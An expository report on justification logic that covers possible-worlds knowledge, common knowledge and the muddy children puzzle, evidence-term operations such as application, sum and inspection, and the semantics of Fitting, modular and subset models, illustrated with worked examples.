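# Justification logic: evidence terms for individual agents and for common knowledge

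## Knowledge, common knowledge and the reasons left out

Justification logic is a family of formal logics for reasoning about what people know or believe and their grounds for it. In epistemic logic, the older formal study of knowledge and belief, one can write that somebody knows something, but not how they know it. In justification logic, instead of "the agent knows F", one writes t:F, read "t is evidence for F", where t is a formal expression that records how the agent put the evidence together.

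The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) opens with an example. Someone claims to know that Abraham Lincoln was tall, and a listener asks how they know. The speaker would naturally reply that they have read about Lincoln's height in several books and seen photographs of him next to other people. Hardly anyone would reply that Lincoln was tall in all situations compatible with what they know, although that is what "knows" means in standard epistemic logic.

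### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Modern epistemic logic goes back to a 1951 work by the philosopher G.H. von Wright and to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka interpreted knowledge by means of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be as far as the sentences under discussion go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains the idea with a woman called Zoe, who wants to feed her hens but only if there is no dog in the yard. Two sentences matter, "there is a hen in the yard" and "there is a dog in the yard", so there are four worlds:

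- w1: a hen and a dog
- w2: a hen and no dog (suppose that this is how things really are)
- w3: a dog and no hen
- w4: neither

Zoe cannot see the yard, but she hears well. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. In w2, she can therefore rule out w3 and w4, where she would hear no clucking, but not w1. Logicians say that w1 is *accessible* to Zoe from w2. A world is accessible to an agent if, for all the agent can tell, it might be the actual one. Every world is accessible from itself, because no information could rule out the world Zoe is in.

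A model consists of a set of worlds, an accessibility relation for each agent i, and a list of which basic sentences are true at which worlds. Write K_i F for "agent i knows F". The clause that gives this formula its meaning is short:

> K_i F is true at a world w if and only if F is true at every world accessible to agent i from w.

At w2 Zoe knows that there is a hen in the yard, because both worlds accessible to her, w1 and w2, contain one. She does not know whether there is a dog, because only one of those worlds contains a dog.

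Three axioms do most of the work in logics of this kind. The arrow → stands for "if … then".

- **Distribution:** K_i(F → G) → (K_i F → K_i G). Someone who knows that F implies G, and knows F, also knows G.
- **Truth:** K_i F → F. Nobody knows a falsehood.
- **Positive introspection:** K_i F → K_i K_i F. Someone who knows F knows that they know it.

There is also a rule, necessitation, by which K_i F is a theorem whenever F is. Classical propositional logic with the distribution axiom and this rule is the logic K, which is distinct from the operator K_i. Adding the truth axiom to K gives T, and adding positive introspection to T gives S4. The truth axiom corresponds to models in which every world is accessible from itself, and positive introspection to models in which any world the agent can reach in two steps is also reachable in one. Distribution holds in every model. The theorems of S4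 are exactly the formulas true at every world of every model with both of these accessibility properties.

Some of the axioms are more plausible than others as claims about real knowers. Most people accept the truth axiom as part of what "know" means, and logicians who drop it usually intend to model belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic, it is still under discussion whether someone who knows something always knows that they know it. Combined with necessitation, the harmless-looking distribution axiom makes the agent know every logical consequence of what they know, a problem called logical omniscience. Zoe's model supports S5, a stronger logic than S4, in which an agent who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it.

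### Two people, and what everybody knows

With more than one agent, each gets a separate accessibility relation, and formulas such as K_1 K_2 F ("agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows F") become possible. Bucheli (2012), in *Justification Logics with Common Knowledge*, has one agent in Bern and another in Calgary. It is sunny in both cities, each agent can see the local weather, and neither has a forecast for the other place. Let F be "it is sunny in Bern". Agent 1, in Bern, knows F and also knows that agent 2 does not know it. Agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows *whether* it is sunny in Bern. That is less than K_2 K_1 F. (Bucheli lists K_2 K_1 F among the truths of the model, but this must be a slip: if agent 2 knew that agent 1 knew F, agent 2 would know F too.)

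Suppose instead that agent 2 finds a webcam, sees sunshine in Bern, and tells nobody. Both agents now know F. When everybody in a group knows F, the group has *mutual knowledge* of F, written E F. But agent 1 still thinks that agent 2 does not know F. Suppose agent 2 then sends a message, "I can see your sunshine", and agent 1 reads it. Agent 1 now knows that agent 2 knows F. But agent 2 cannot be sure that anyone has read the message, so agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows F.

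On a video call, agent 1 points the camera out of the window, and each agent sees the sun and sees the other looking at it. Now everybody knows F, everybody knows that everybody knows F, and so on without end. F has become *common knowledge*, written C F.

This first description is an infinite conjunction of E F, E E F, E E E F and so on. In a model, it means that F is true at every world reachable from the present one by a finite chain of steps, each following either agent's accessibility relation. Bucheli notes that the view is usually credited to the philosopher David Lewis, although Lewis's own account is based on what people have reason to believe.

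A second description avoids the endless list. Common knowledge of F is a condition under which everybody knows both F and that the condition itself holds. In symbols, C F is equivalent to E(F ∧ C F), where ∧ is "and". Logicians call a solution to such an equation a fixed point. The description looks circular, and it does not pick out a single condition. A contradiction also satisfies it, because nobody can know a contradiction and so both sides are false. Common knowledge is the *greatest* fixed point, meaning the weakest condition that fits, which holds in the most worlds. It follows that any condition which guarantees that everybody knows both F and that the condition holds is enough for common knowledge of F. This is the induction principle. "The two of us are on this call, looking at the same sunny street" is such a condition, which explains how two people can reach common knowledge without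 working through infinitely many thoughts.

The muddy children puzzle, which Bucheli also works through, shows why the upper levels matter. Of three children, the first and third have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own, so every child knows that at least one child is muddy. But this is not common knowledge, because the third child thinks it possible that only the first is muddy, and in that case the first would see two clean foreheads and think it possible that nobody is muddy. Their father then announces that at least one of them is muddy. He asks whether they know who is muddy, and all three answer no. When he asks again, the two muddy children answer yes. The third has worked out that the first would have answered yes the first time after seeing only clean foreheads, and the first has reasoned in the same way about the third. Every child already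 knew what the father announced, but his announcement made it common knowledge, and without that the children could not have solved the puzzle.

### All situations, or some reason

E and C are built from the operators K_i, so they lack whatever K_i lacks. C F is true in the same way whether the two agents share a video call or heard the weather announced over a loudspeaker in the same room, and the formula does not record which.

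Philosophers trace the proposal that knowledge is justified true belief back to Plato. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justification logic points out, epistemic logic covers only belief and truth. It represents belief with accessible worlds, since an agent believes what holds in all of them, and truth with the truth axiom, but it has no symbol for justification.

The claims "F holds in all situations the agent considers possible" and "there exists a reason for F" differ in logical form. The first is universal, so it is true when none of those situations is a counterexample. The second is existential, and the way to establish it is to produce the reason. Validity and provability differ in the same way, since a formula is valid if it is true in all models and provable if there exists a proof of it. For many logics, a completeness theorem establishes that the two coincide,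 but a proof is still something one can inspect, copy and extend, while truth in all models is not.

The possible-worlds definition of knowledge also does not capture differences in the reasons for what an agent knows. Fermat's Last Theorem and the equation 0 = 0 are both provable, so they are true in the same possible worlds, and under this definition an agent who knows one knows the other. But a proof that 0 = 0 does not prove Fermat's Last Theorem. When a mathematician claims to know a theorem, colleagues normally assume that a proof is available, and in that sense knowing that 0 = 0 is very different from knowing Fermat's Last Theorem.

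Bucheli calls knowledge written as K_i F *implicit* because this notation expresses that agent i knows F but leaves out the reason. *Explicit* knowledge includes the reason.

### Where the terms came from

The idea of attaching a term to a claim came from the foundations of mathematics. L.E.J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, held that a mathematical statement is true only if it has a proof. In the early 1930s Arend Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov spelled out what this means for compound statements, treating proofs as objects that one can take apart and combine. A proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a construction that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

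Kurt Gödel wanted to explain this kind of truth within classical logic. In 1933 he added an operator □ to classical logic, read □F as "F is provable", and gave it the laws of S4, with □ in place of K_i. Putting □ in front of every part of an intuitionistic theorem produces a theorem of S4. Artemov (2007) adds in *On Two Models of Provability* that a Russian paper by Orlov had proposed much the same operator and translation in 1928, though over a weaker base logic.

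Gödel also saw that his reading did not quite work. Suppose □F means "F has a proof in formal arithmetic". Take F to be the false equation 0 = 1. The truth axiom then amounts to the statement that arithmetic is consistent, and necessitation makes this statement provable in arithmetic. Gödel's own second incompleteness theorem rules that out. S4 was left as what Artemov calls "a provability calculus without a provability semantics". (The logic that formal provability does obey is a different one, GL, which lacks the truth axiom. Robert Solovay established this in 1976.)

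In the technical report *Explicit Provability*, Artemov (1998) explains that the arithmetical formula for "F is provable" means only that some number codes a proof of F. Arithmetic has nonstandard models, which contain elements beyond the ordinary numbers, and one of these may make the formula true even when no real derivation of F exists. So the step from "there is a proof of F" to F can fail. The step is safe if it starts from "t is a proof of F", where t is a particular proof.

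Gödel had thought of this too. In a lecture in Vienna in 1938, he suggested interpreting S4 with statements of the form "t is a proof of F", and sketched operations for combining and checking proofs. Fitting (2018) explains in *What Are Justification Logics?* that different occurrences of □ in one formula can then stand for different proofs, and "there is" drops out of the formula. The lecture was not published until 1995, by which time Sergei Artemov had found the same idea independently. He presented his Logic of Proofs (LP) at meetings in Amsterdam and Münster in 1994, proved the main results in full in a technical report in 1995, and published the standard account, *Explicit Provability and Constructive Semantics*, in 2001. Gödel's sketch needed one more operation to match all of S4. With that operation included, Artemov showed that one can replace every □ in a theorem of S4 with a suitable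 proof term and get a theorem of LP, a procedure known as realization.

S4 was also used as a logic of knowledge. If its operator leaves out a proof when read as provability, it may leave out a reason when read as knowledge. Melvin Fitting gave LP a possible-worlds semantics in 2005, and Artemov used justifications in an account of common knowledge in 2006. The name "justification logic" dates from 2008, when Artemov applied the method to well-known philosophical puzzles about knowledge.

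Books, photographs and webcams can mislead, unlike a mathematical proof, which cannot have a false conclusion. The principle that evidence guarantees truth therefore became optional outside mathematics. The models in *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (2017) also separate the justifications that an agent accepts from those that produce knowledge, so an agent may rely on a bad reason and ignore a good one.

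### Notation

Authors use different symbols (Fitting writes ⊃ for →, and Bucheli writes an indexed box for K_i), so this report uses the ones in the table. The letter t stands for an *evidence term* (or justification term), a formal expression that names a piece of evidence. A formula such as t:F is a *justification assertion*.

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| K_i F | agent i knows F |
| E F | everybody in the group knows F (mutual knowledge) |
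| C F | F is common knowledge in the group |
| t:F | t is evidence for F, where there is only one agent |
| [t]_i F | t is agent i's evidence for F |
| [t]_E F | t is evidence for mutual knowledge of F |
| [t]_C F | t is evidence for common knowledge of F |
| t:^r F | t is evidence of degree r for F |

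## Evidence terms and the operations on them

In a justification assertion t:F, an evidence term stands before the colon and a formula after it. The terms of the Logic of Proofs (LP), Artemov's original system, come from a short list of rules:

- Every variable x, y, z, … is a term.
- Every constant a, b, c, … is a term.
- If s and t are terms, so are s·t and s+t.
- If t is a term, so is !t.

Variables stand for arbitrary pieces of evidence. Constants stand for evidence in favour of basic principles, which the logic does not analyse further.

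The formulas are sentence letters such as P and Q, the contradiction ⊥, implications F → G, and justification assertions t:F. Logicians define the other connectives from these. For example, ¬F ("not F") is short for F → ⊥. Because t:F is itself a formula, it can follow another colon, as in s:(t:F), which means that s is evidence that t is evidence for F.

The grammar allows any term in front of any formula, so x:F is well formed even if x has nothing to do with F. The axioms determine which assertions follow from which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justification logic lays down rules for the relation between t and F, as ordinary logic does for "or", without analysing what it is for t to justify F.

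### Application

The axiom for application is

> s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G)

Suppose Zoe's years of keeping hens give her evidence s that if something is clucking, then there is a hen in the yard. Listening gives her evidence t that something is clucking. Then s·t is evidence that there is a hen in the yard. The order matters because the evidence for the implication comes first.

This is the distribution axiom of epistemic logic with explicit evidence terms. In the older axiom, the same operator K_i precedes the premises and the conclusion, so the conclusion looks no harder to know than the premises. Here the conclusion has a longer term than either premise, and a remote consequence may need a very long term.

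Evidence t for F need not be evidence for G, even when G follows trivially from F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Justification Logic* gives a model in which x is evidence for P but not for P∧P. To make this less surprising, it suggests replacing P∧P with a conjunction that repeats P as many times as there are elementary particles in the universe. Recognising that this conjunction is equivalent to P takes work. Given evidence c for P → P∧P, one can do the work explicitly by applying c to x, which gives (c·x):(P∧P).

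Some logicians prefer to do without application. In *Knowledge, Justification, and Adequate Reasons* (2014), a reason for both F → G and F is also a reason for G, and reasons do not combine into more complex ones. This keeps the reasons simple, but their structure no longer matches that of a derivation.

The axiom also doesn't specify whether the agent has drawn the inference. In *A new framework for justification logic*, Giordani (2015) distinguishes evidence that is admissible for a claim from evidence that an agent has admitted for it. He uses Aristotle's example of a learner who knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles but has not realised that a certain figure in a semicircle is a triangle. The learner has potential knowledge about the figure, which learning makes explicit. Giordani thinks the usual axioms suit only an ideal agent, who admits s·t as soon as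 they have admitted s and t. In his system for less ideal agents, they are only in a position to admit s·t after further steps of inference. He makes the same change for sum and inspection.

### Sum

Sum has two axioms:

> s:F → (s+t):F  and  t:F → (s+t):F

The encyclopedia illustrates s+t with a two-volume encyclopedia whose volumes are s and t. If volume s contains enough to justify F, so does the set s+t, whatever t contains. In LP, where terms stand for mathematical proofs, s+t can be the two proofs written one after the other.

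The sum operation pools evidence without deriving new conclusions from it. If s is evidence for F and t is evidence for G, then s+t is evidence for F and also evidence for G, but the axioms do not make it evidence for F∧G. Constructing evidence for F∧G requires application. One also cannot tell from (s+t):F which of the two terms supports F.

This last feature is useful when one knows that one of two terms is good evidence but not which. Suppose that either x is evidence for A or y is evidence for B. Let a be evidence for A → A∨B, where ∨ is "or", and let b be evidence for B → A∨B. In the first case a·x is evidence for A∨B, and in the second b·y is. The single term a·x + b·y works in both cases:

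> (x:A ∨ y:B) → (a·x + b·y):(A∨B)

Realization, the procedure that replaces knowledge operators with terms, often has to merge two terms in this way.

### Inspection and negative introspection

The axiom for inspection is

> t:F → !t:(t:F)

If t is evidence for F, then !t is evidence that t is evidence for F. Such evidence often has a physical form, such as a referee's report certifying that a proof is correct or the output of a program that has checked a formal proof. Applying ! again gives !!t, which is evidence for !t:(t:F), and so on.

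The term !t is evidence that t is evidence for F, but it need not be evidence for F itself, just as a referee's report on a proof adds no new argument for the theorem. In logics where evidence can mislead, F can be false even when t:F and !t:(t:F) are both true.

A checker that approves good proofs ought to reject bad ones as well. With this in mind, the logicians Pacuit and Rubtsova studied a further operation, negative introspection:

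> ¬(t:F) → ?t:(¬(t:F))

If t is not evidence for F, then ?t is evidence that t is not evidence for F. No mathematical proof can serve as ?t. Inspection is possible for proofs because a proof t is finite and has finitely many conclusions, so a single further proof !t can verify all of them. But there are infinitely many formulas that t does not prove, and ?t would have to establish this for each of them. No finite proof can do so, because it has only finitely many conclusions. Actual proof checkers avoid the problem because they take both the proof and the formula as inputs and give a separate verdict on each pair, whereas ?t depends only on t.

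Negative introspection was the first operation that did not fit the idea of evidence terms as abstract proofs. It demands a lot of an ordinary agent, who must always have evidence of what a given piece of evidence fails to support.

### What the agent accepts without argument

A constant specification lists the logical axioms that the agent accepts as justified and the constants that justify them. Its entries have the form e₁:A, where A is an axiom, or e₂:(e₁:A), or longer chains of the same kind. If a chain is on the list, so are the shorter chains inside it. If the logic has the inspection operator !, the longer chains are unnecessary, because !e₁ can justify e₁:A in place of e₂.

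Different lists describe different agents:

- **Empty.** The agent is an absolute sceptic about logic, for whom no formula is provably justified. Such an agent can still draw conditional conclusions of the form "if x is evidence for A and y is evidence for B, then t is evidence for F".
- **Axiomatically appropriate.** Every axiom has some constant, and so does every entry on the list. The agent accepts all of the logic's axioms, and also accepts that they are justified.
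- **Total.** Every constant is evidence for every axiom. The agent accepts just as much as in the previous case but does not distinguish one basic principle from another.

Agents between the extremes accept some axioms and not others. This is useful outside epistemology, for example when t:A means that A is obligatory for reason t. Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues (2023), in *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic*, mention an application to Ross's paradox. Standard logics of obligation imply that anyone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it. In justification logic, that step needs evidence for A → A∨B. If the specification supplies none, directly or through other axioms, the reason for posting the letter does not become a reason for posting it or burning it.

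### From J to the Logic of Proofs

The basic justification logic, J₀, consists of classical propositional logic, the axioms for application and sum, and an empty constant specification. Its only rule of inference is modus ponens, by which G follows from F → G and F. Adding the total constant specification to J₀ gives J. The evidence in J may be misleading, so J suits belief better than knowledge.

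Factivity excludes misleading evidence:

> t:F → F

Factivity is the truth axiom with a term in place of the modal operator. Adding factivity, inspection or both to J produces the other main systems. In each of these, the constant specification also covers the added axioms.

| Logic | Added to J | Counterpart without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| J | nothing | K |
| JT | factivity | T |
| J4 | inspection | K4 (K with positive introspection) |
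| LP | factivity and inspection | S4 |
| JT45 | factivity, inspection and negative introspection | S5 |

Factivity is a strong assumption. As Fitting notes, LP proves that no terms s and t can be evidence for X and ¬X respectively, since X and ¬X would then both be true. This is right for proofs but not for the testimony of witnesses in a trial, who may contradict each other. A weaker axiom, ¬(t:⊥), forbids evidence for a contradiction. It allows evidence for a false claim but still rules out conflicting testimony. Since ¬X is short for X → ⊥, application gives (t·s):⊥ from s:X and t:¬X. J and J4 have neither axiom, so they allow such conflicts. Even factivity doesn't guarantee knowledge, because someone can hold a true belief for a reason that has little to do with its truth.

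### A term as a record of reasoning

Suppose someone in Bern looks out of the window and sees that it is sunny there, then checks a webcam and sees that it is sunny in Calgary. Let A be "it is sunny in Bern" and B "it is sunny in Calgary". The view from the window is x, and the webcam picture is y. The constant specification includes a constant c for one axiom of propositional logic. The derivation, adapted from the encyclopedia's supplement, goes as follows:

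1. c:(A → (B → A∧B)), from the constant specification
2. x:A, assumption
3. (c·x):(B → A∧B), from 1 and 2 by application
4. y:B, assumption
5. ((c·x)·y):(A∧B), from 3 and 4 by application

The final term, read from the inside out, shows that the person applied a logical principle c to what they saw through the window, then applied the result to what they saw on the webcam. The corresponding theorem in ordinary epistemic logic, K_i A ∧ K_i B → K_i(A∧B), omits this history. Someone who had checked Calgary first might have used a constant d for B → (A → A∧B) and ended with a different term, ((d·y)·x), for the same conclusion.

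How much a term records about a person's reasoning depends on the constant specification, which determines which axioms the constant c is evidence for. Under a total specification, c is evidence for every axiom, so the term doesn't show which one the person used.

The same method works for any proof, and the general result is called *internalization*. If the constant specification is axiomatically appropriate and F is a theorem, then t:F is also a theorem for some term t. One proves this by induction on the derivation of F, finding a term for each formula in turn.

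- If the line is an axiom A, the specification contains e:A for some constant e. That constant is the term.
- If the line is itself an entry in the specification, the specification also contains that entry with a further constant in front of it. Again the constant is the term.
- Otherwise the line, G, follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines, X → G and X. These already have terms, so s:(X → G) and t:X are theorems. By the application axiom, (s·t):G is a theorem too.

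The last line is F, so F has a term. Each constant in that term corresponds to an axiom or an entry in the specification, and each dot corresponds to a use of modus ponens. The argument uses neither sum nor inspection. The same argument covers JT, J4 and LP, because those logics add axioms but no rules. It also extends to derivations from assumptions, with a variable assigned to each assumption, as with x and y in the weather example.

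Internalization is the counterpart of necessitation, the rule that makes every theorem known. Like necessitation, it applies only to theorems. The formula F → t:F is not generally provable, since many statements are true without anyone having evidence for them.

### Whether more evidence can be worse

The sum axioms are questionable for ordinary evidence. Suppose s is a photograph in which Lincoln towers over the people next to him, and F is the claim that he was tall. Let t be a letter in which the photographer admits standing him on a box. Someone with both the photograph and the letter has little reason to believe F. But under the axioms, s:F implies (s+t):F for any t, including the letter. Factivity does not help, because Lincoln really was tall. Even if the letter is a hoax, a person who reads it should still have doubts about the photograph.

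One reply is to read s+t more modestly. The encyclopedia also describes sum as the claim that one of s and t justifies F, "without bothering to specify which". On this reading the letter causes no problem, because the photograph still shows a tall man. The reading also fits mathematics, where adding lines to the end of a correct proof doesn't invalidate it. However, it means that s+t is not the agent's total evidence in the sense that matters for deciding what to believe, because sum records what each item supports on its own and leaves out how the items bear on one another.

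A logician can use sum only to collect reasons and weigh them separately. A contribution to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) does this. Its base logic is a version of JT with the usual sum axioms, and a further procedure determines whether to accept t as a justification for F, given other available reasons that might defeat it.

Even when nothing defeats the evidence, sum can lose information. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, discusses somebody who wants to know why a forest burned and thinks the cause may have been lightning, arson, a campfire or a faulty power line. Each possible cause has its own explanation, and the sum of all four covers every possibility the person has in mind but no longer identifies what caused the fire. Wei suggests that this is why earlier logics of "knowing why" leave sum out. Wei keeps sum but gives each explanation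 a grade, and a sum always has a lower grade than the weaker of its two parts, unless that part already has grade zero. Combining explanations of grades 2 and 3 gives one of grade 1 at most, and an explanation of grade zero supports no claim to understanding.

*Semirings of Evidence* (2023) offers another way to weaken the operation. Its sum axiom replaces the usual "or" with "and", so s+t inherits a claim when s and t both support it. The photographer's letter does not support the claim that Lincoln was tall, so this axiom does not guarantee that the photograph and the letter combined support it.

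The clearest case for removing sum altogether comes from conflicting obligations. Faroldi and colleagues discuss a dilemma of Sartre's in which somebody has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. Let A be "I meet Jones", s the first promise and t the second, so that s:A and t:¬A. We can reasonably require that no *single* reason makes both A and ¬A obligatory. But the sum axioms combine the two promises into a single reason, s+t, which makes both obligatory. With sum, the requirement therefore also rules out conflicts between different reasons, although people do make incompatible promises. The two promises can coexist in the system JNoC⁻, which has the requirement but no sum.

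Removing sum does not prevent the contradiction if the constant specification is total. As with the witnesses, application gives (t·s):⊥. A constant e that is evidence for both ⊥ → A and ⊥ → ¬A then makes e·(t·s) a reason for both A and ¬A. Preventing this also requires that no constant be evidence for both implications.

### Programs as evidence

In the weather example, the constant c is evidence for a logical principle but has no parts. *Justification Logic of the Lambda Calculus* (Ghilezan and Padhiar, 2026) replaces such constants with terms that have internal structure. The lambda calculus is a notation for functions in which λx.t is the function that takes an input x and returns t. By a well-known correspondence between programs and proofs, a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B is itself a proof of A → B.

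Their evidence terms are lambda terms together with inspection. There is no sum, and there are no constants, so there is no constant specification. Besides the axioms for application, inspection and factivity, the logic has one for pairs, by which ⟨s,t⟩ is evidence for A∧B if s is evidence for A and t for B, and one for functions, by which λx.t is evidence for A → B if x:A implies t:B. In the weather example, the evidence for A∧B is now ⟨x,y⟩, and λx.λy.⟨x,y⟩, a program that takes two proofs and pairs them, replaces c. Internalization still holds, and for a theorem of the underlying logic it produces an ordinary lambda term that proves the theorem.

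The underlying logic is intuitionistic, and the terms behave like proofs and programs rather than empirical evidence such as photographs or webcams. For any variable x, the logic proves A → x:A. Inspection gives x:A → !x:(x:A), the function axiom turns this into evidence λx.!x for A → x:A, and factivity then gives the implication itself. Ghilezan and Padhiar interpret this to mean that a variable can stand for a proof of any formula. If x were a particular person's evidence, the same theorem would make it evidence for every truth. In J and LP, x:A is an assumption about what x supports and does not follow from A.

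## Admissible evidence and the models that interpret it

The axioms for evidence terms do not determine whether a particular assertion, such as x:A, is true in a given situation. To determine this, a *Fitting model* adds an *evidence function* to the worlds and accessibility relation of epistemic logic. For each world, this function specifies the formulas for which each term is admissible evidence.

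The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares admissible evidence to testimony that a court lets a jury hear. The testimony is relevant to the case, but the jury has yet to decide whether to believe it. *First-order justification logic with constant domain semantics* (2018) likewise describes admissible evidence as relevant but not necessarily correct.

An evidence function must meet three conditions, which correspond to application, sum and the constant specification:

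- If s is admissible evidence for F → G at a world, and t is admissible evidence for F there, then s·t is admissible evidence for G there.
- If s or t is admissible evidence for F at a world, so is s+t.
- If the constant specification contains c:A, then c is admissible evidence for A at every world.

The clause for justification assertions has two parts:

t:F is true at a world w if and only if t is admissible evidence for F at w and F is true at every world accessible from w.

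The second part is the old clause for K_i F, so a Fitting model can also interpret K_i, and t:F → K_i F is true at every world.

The application axiom holds at every world w. Suppose s:(F → G) and t:F are true at w. Then s·t is admissible evidence for G at w, by the first condition. F → G and F are also both true at every world accessible from w, so G is too. Hence (s·t):G is true at w. For any constant specification, the theorems of the basic logic with that specification are exactly the formulas true at every world of every Fitting model that meets it.

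### Two ways to lack a justified belief

In the earlier example, Zoe can hear her hen but cannot tell whether there is a dog in the yard. Only two worlds matter here. In w1 there is a hen and a dog, and in w2, the actual world, there is a hen but no dog. Each world is accessible from itself and from the other. H stands for "there is a hen in the yard" and D for "there is a dog in the yard".

The term x stands for the clucking, and y stands for a neighbour's note saying that the dog is indoors. The neighbour is forgetful, so Zoe still thinks that the dog may be outside. At both worlds, x is admissible evidence for H and y is admissible evidence for ¬D. The constant specification is empty. Apart from sums that include x or y, no other term is admissible evidence for anything.

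At w2, x:H is true, because the clucking is admissible evidence for H and H is true at both worlds. But y:¬D is false at w2. Although the note is admissible evidence for ¬D and there is no dog at w2, Zoe does not believe ¬D, because it is false at w1.

Now let G be the long-winded claim (H∧D) ∨ (H∧¬D), "there is a hen and a dog in the yard, or a hen and no dog". G is true at both worlds, so Zoe believes it in the sense of epistemic logic. But no term is admissible evidence for G, so t:G is false for every t. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* gives two reasons for not knowing something in a Fitting model, either because the claim fails in some accessible world or because no justification for it is available.

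Stronger logics need further conditions. Factivity holds if every world is accessible from itself. For inspection, accessibility must be transitive, as for positive introspection, and !t must be admissible evidence for t:F wherever t is admissible evidence for F. Evidence that is admissible for a formula at one world must also be admissible for it at every world accessible from that one. Otherwise t:F could be true at w and false at some world accessible from w, and then !t:(t:F) would be false at w.

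Models for negative introspection exclude cases like the neighbour's note. In those models, ?t is admissible evidence for ¬(t:F) wherever t is not admissible evidence for F. At w2, y:¬D is false, so under the axiom ?y must be evidence for ¬(y:¬D). But the note is admissible evidence for ¬D, so this condition does not guarantee that. Logicians therefore also require that terms be admissible evidence only for what the agent believes.

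### Evidence for everything believed

Fitting also studied models in which nobody believes anything without evidence. A model is *fully explanatory* if, whenever F is true at every world accessible from w, t:F is true at w for some term t. Zoe's model is not fully explanatory, because she has no evidence for G.

A theorem is true at every world, so the agent believes it, and a fully explanatory model must contain evidence for it. If the constant specification is axiomatically appropriate, internalization guarantees this evidence, and the basic logic is also complete for fully explanatory models. The encyclopedia describes this kind of completeness as equivalent, in an appropriate sense, to internalization.

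Suppose Zoe accepts all the axioms of logic. Since H → G is a theorem, there is a term u for which u:(H → G) is a theorem, and u·x is then evidence for G. Her model may still not be fully explanatory, because she also believes ¬(y:¬D), since y:¬D is false at both worlds. This belief does not follow logically from H and ¬D, so she may be unable to construct evidence for it from the clucking, the note and logical axioms.

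*Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* treats full explanation as a hidden assumption of ordinary epistemic logic. It starts from justifications and counts a world v as accessible from u if every formula with evidence at u is true at v. Every formula with evidence at u is then true at all accessible worlds, but a formula true at all accessible worlds may lack evidence at u. Recovering an ordinary possible-worlds model requires assuming full explanation, which rules out such formulas, and also that all terms are evidence for the same formulas.

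### Sets of formulas

Logicians still use Fitting's models. For example, Yavorskaya and Popova (2025) adapt them to a logic with quantifiers in *On Semantics of First-Order Justification Logic with Binding Modalities*. The same logics also have other models, which differ in what a term stands for.

| Models | What a term t stands for | When t:F is true |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | at each world, the formulas for which t is admissible evidence | F is one of these formulas and is true at every accessible world |
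| Single-world | a set of formulas | F is in the set (in some versions for factive evidence, F must also be true) |
| Modular | at each world, a set of formulas | F is in the set for that world |
| Subset | at each world, a set of worlds, which may include impossible ones | F is true at every world in the set |

All four kinds are complete for the basic logic, so the choice among them does not affect its theorems.

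Mkrtychev introduced single-world models in 1997, before Fitting's models. Zoe's case shows why one world is enough. If we keep only w2 and assign the set {H} to x and the empty set to y, every formula without K_i has the same truth value as it had at w2 in the larger model. *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge* (2010) makes the point that the evidence function completely takes over the role of accessibility. But the smaller model no longer shows that Zoe had a note and doubted it, since y is now evidence for nothing.

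Mkrtychev used his small models to show that LP is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. *NEXP-completeness and Universal Hardness Results for Justification Logic* (2015) gives a related result for a family of logics that includes some with several agents. Any formula of length n that can be true is true in a Fitting model with at most 2ⁿ worlds, in which admissibility alone determines whether t:F is true.

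Kuznets and Studer, in *Justifications, Ontology, and Conservativity*, object that Fitting's clause mixes justification with truth, because t:F depends partly on whether F is true at the accessible worlds. Courts use evidence to find out what is true, which would be circular if the acceptability of the evidence depended on that truth. A defender of Fitting can answer that in his models t:F depends on truth but admissibility does not, and that t:F can be read as "the agent believes F, and t is relevant evidence for it". The objection is stronger if t:F is supposed to mean only that t is evidence for F.

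Artemov's modular models remove truth from the clause for t:F. At each world a term stands for a set of formulas, and t:F is true if F is in that set. Artemov had worked this out only for the basic logic, and Kuznets and Studer extended it to 24 families of logics. They keep a connection with belief by requiring that every formula in a term's set at w be true at all worlds accessible from w, a condition they call "justification yields belief".

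One advantage is that some of Fitting's extra conditions can be derived. Suppose that F is in t's set at a world a, that b is accessible from a, and that the logic has inspection. Then t:F is in !t's set at a. Since justification yields belief, t:F is true at b, so F is in t's set at b. Evidence therefore carries over to accessible worlds without a separate condition.

But the requirement also brings back the dependence on accessible worlds, as a restriction on models instead of a part of the clause. Zoe's note still cannot justify ¬D while she doubts it. Lehmann and Studer (2023) note in *Belief Expansion in Subset Models* that more recent versions of modular models drop the requirement. In those versions, y:¬D can be true at w2 although Zoe does not believe ¬D. That suits the reading "t is evidence for F", but t:F no longer implies that the agent believes F.

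### Sets of worlds

One can also think of evidence as narrowing down the possibilities. Van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2013), in *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, point out that the intuitive notion of evidence has both semantic and syntactic features. In their logic, a piece of evidence is a set of worlds that the agent has reason to believe contains the actual one. Lehmann and Studer (2020), in *Subset models for justification logic*, interpret evidence terms in a similar way. Each term stands for a set of worlds, and it is evidence for a formula if the formula is true at all of them. If the evidence is factive, the set must include the actual world. The set for s+t lies within the overlap of the sets for s and t, so combining evidence never adds possibilities.

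If all the worlds obey classical logic, this makes evidence too coarse. H and G are true at exactly the same worlds, so if the clucking is evidence for H, it is also evidence for G. As Faroldi and colleagues observe, any reason for one axiom would also be a reason for every other axiom, and the constant specification would lose its purpose. Pooling the clucking and the note would even produce evidence for H∧¬D without using application.

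Lehmann and Studer therefore add impossible worlds, at which formulas can have any truth values. Let v be an impossible world where H is true and G is false, and include v in the set for x. Then x:H is true and x:G is false.

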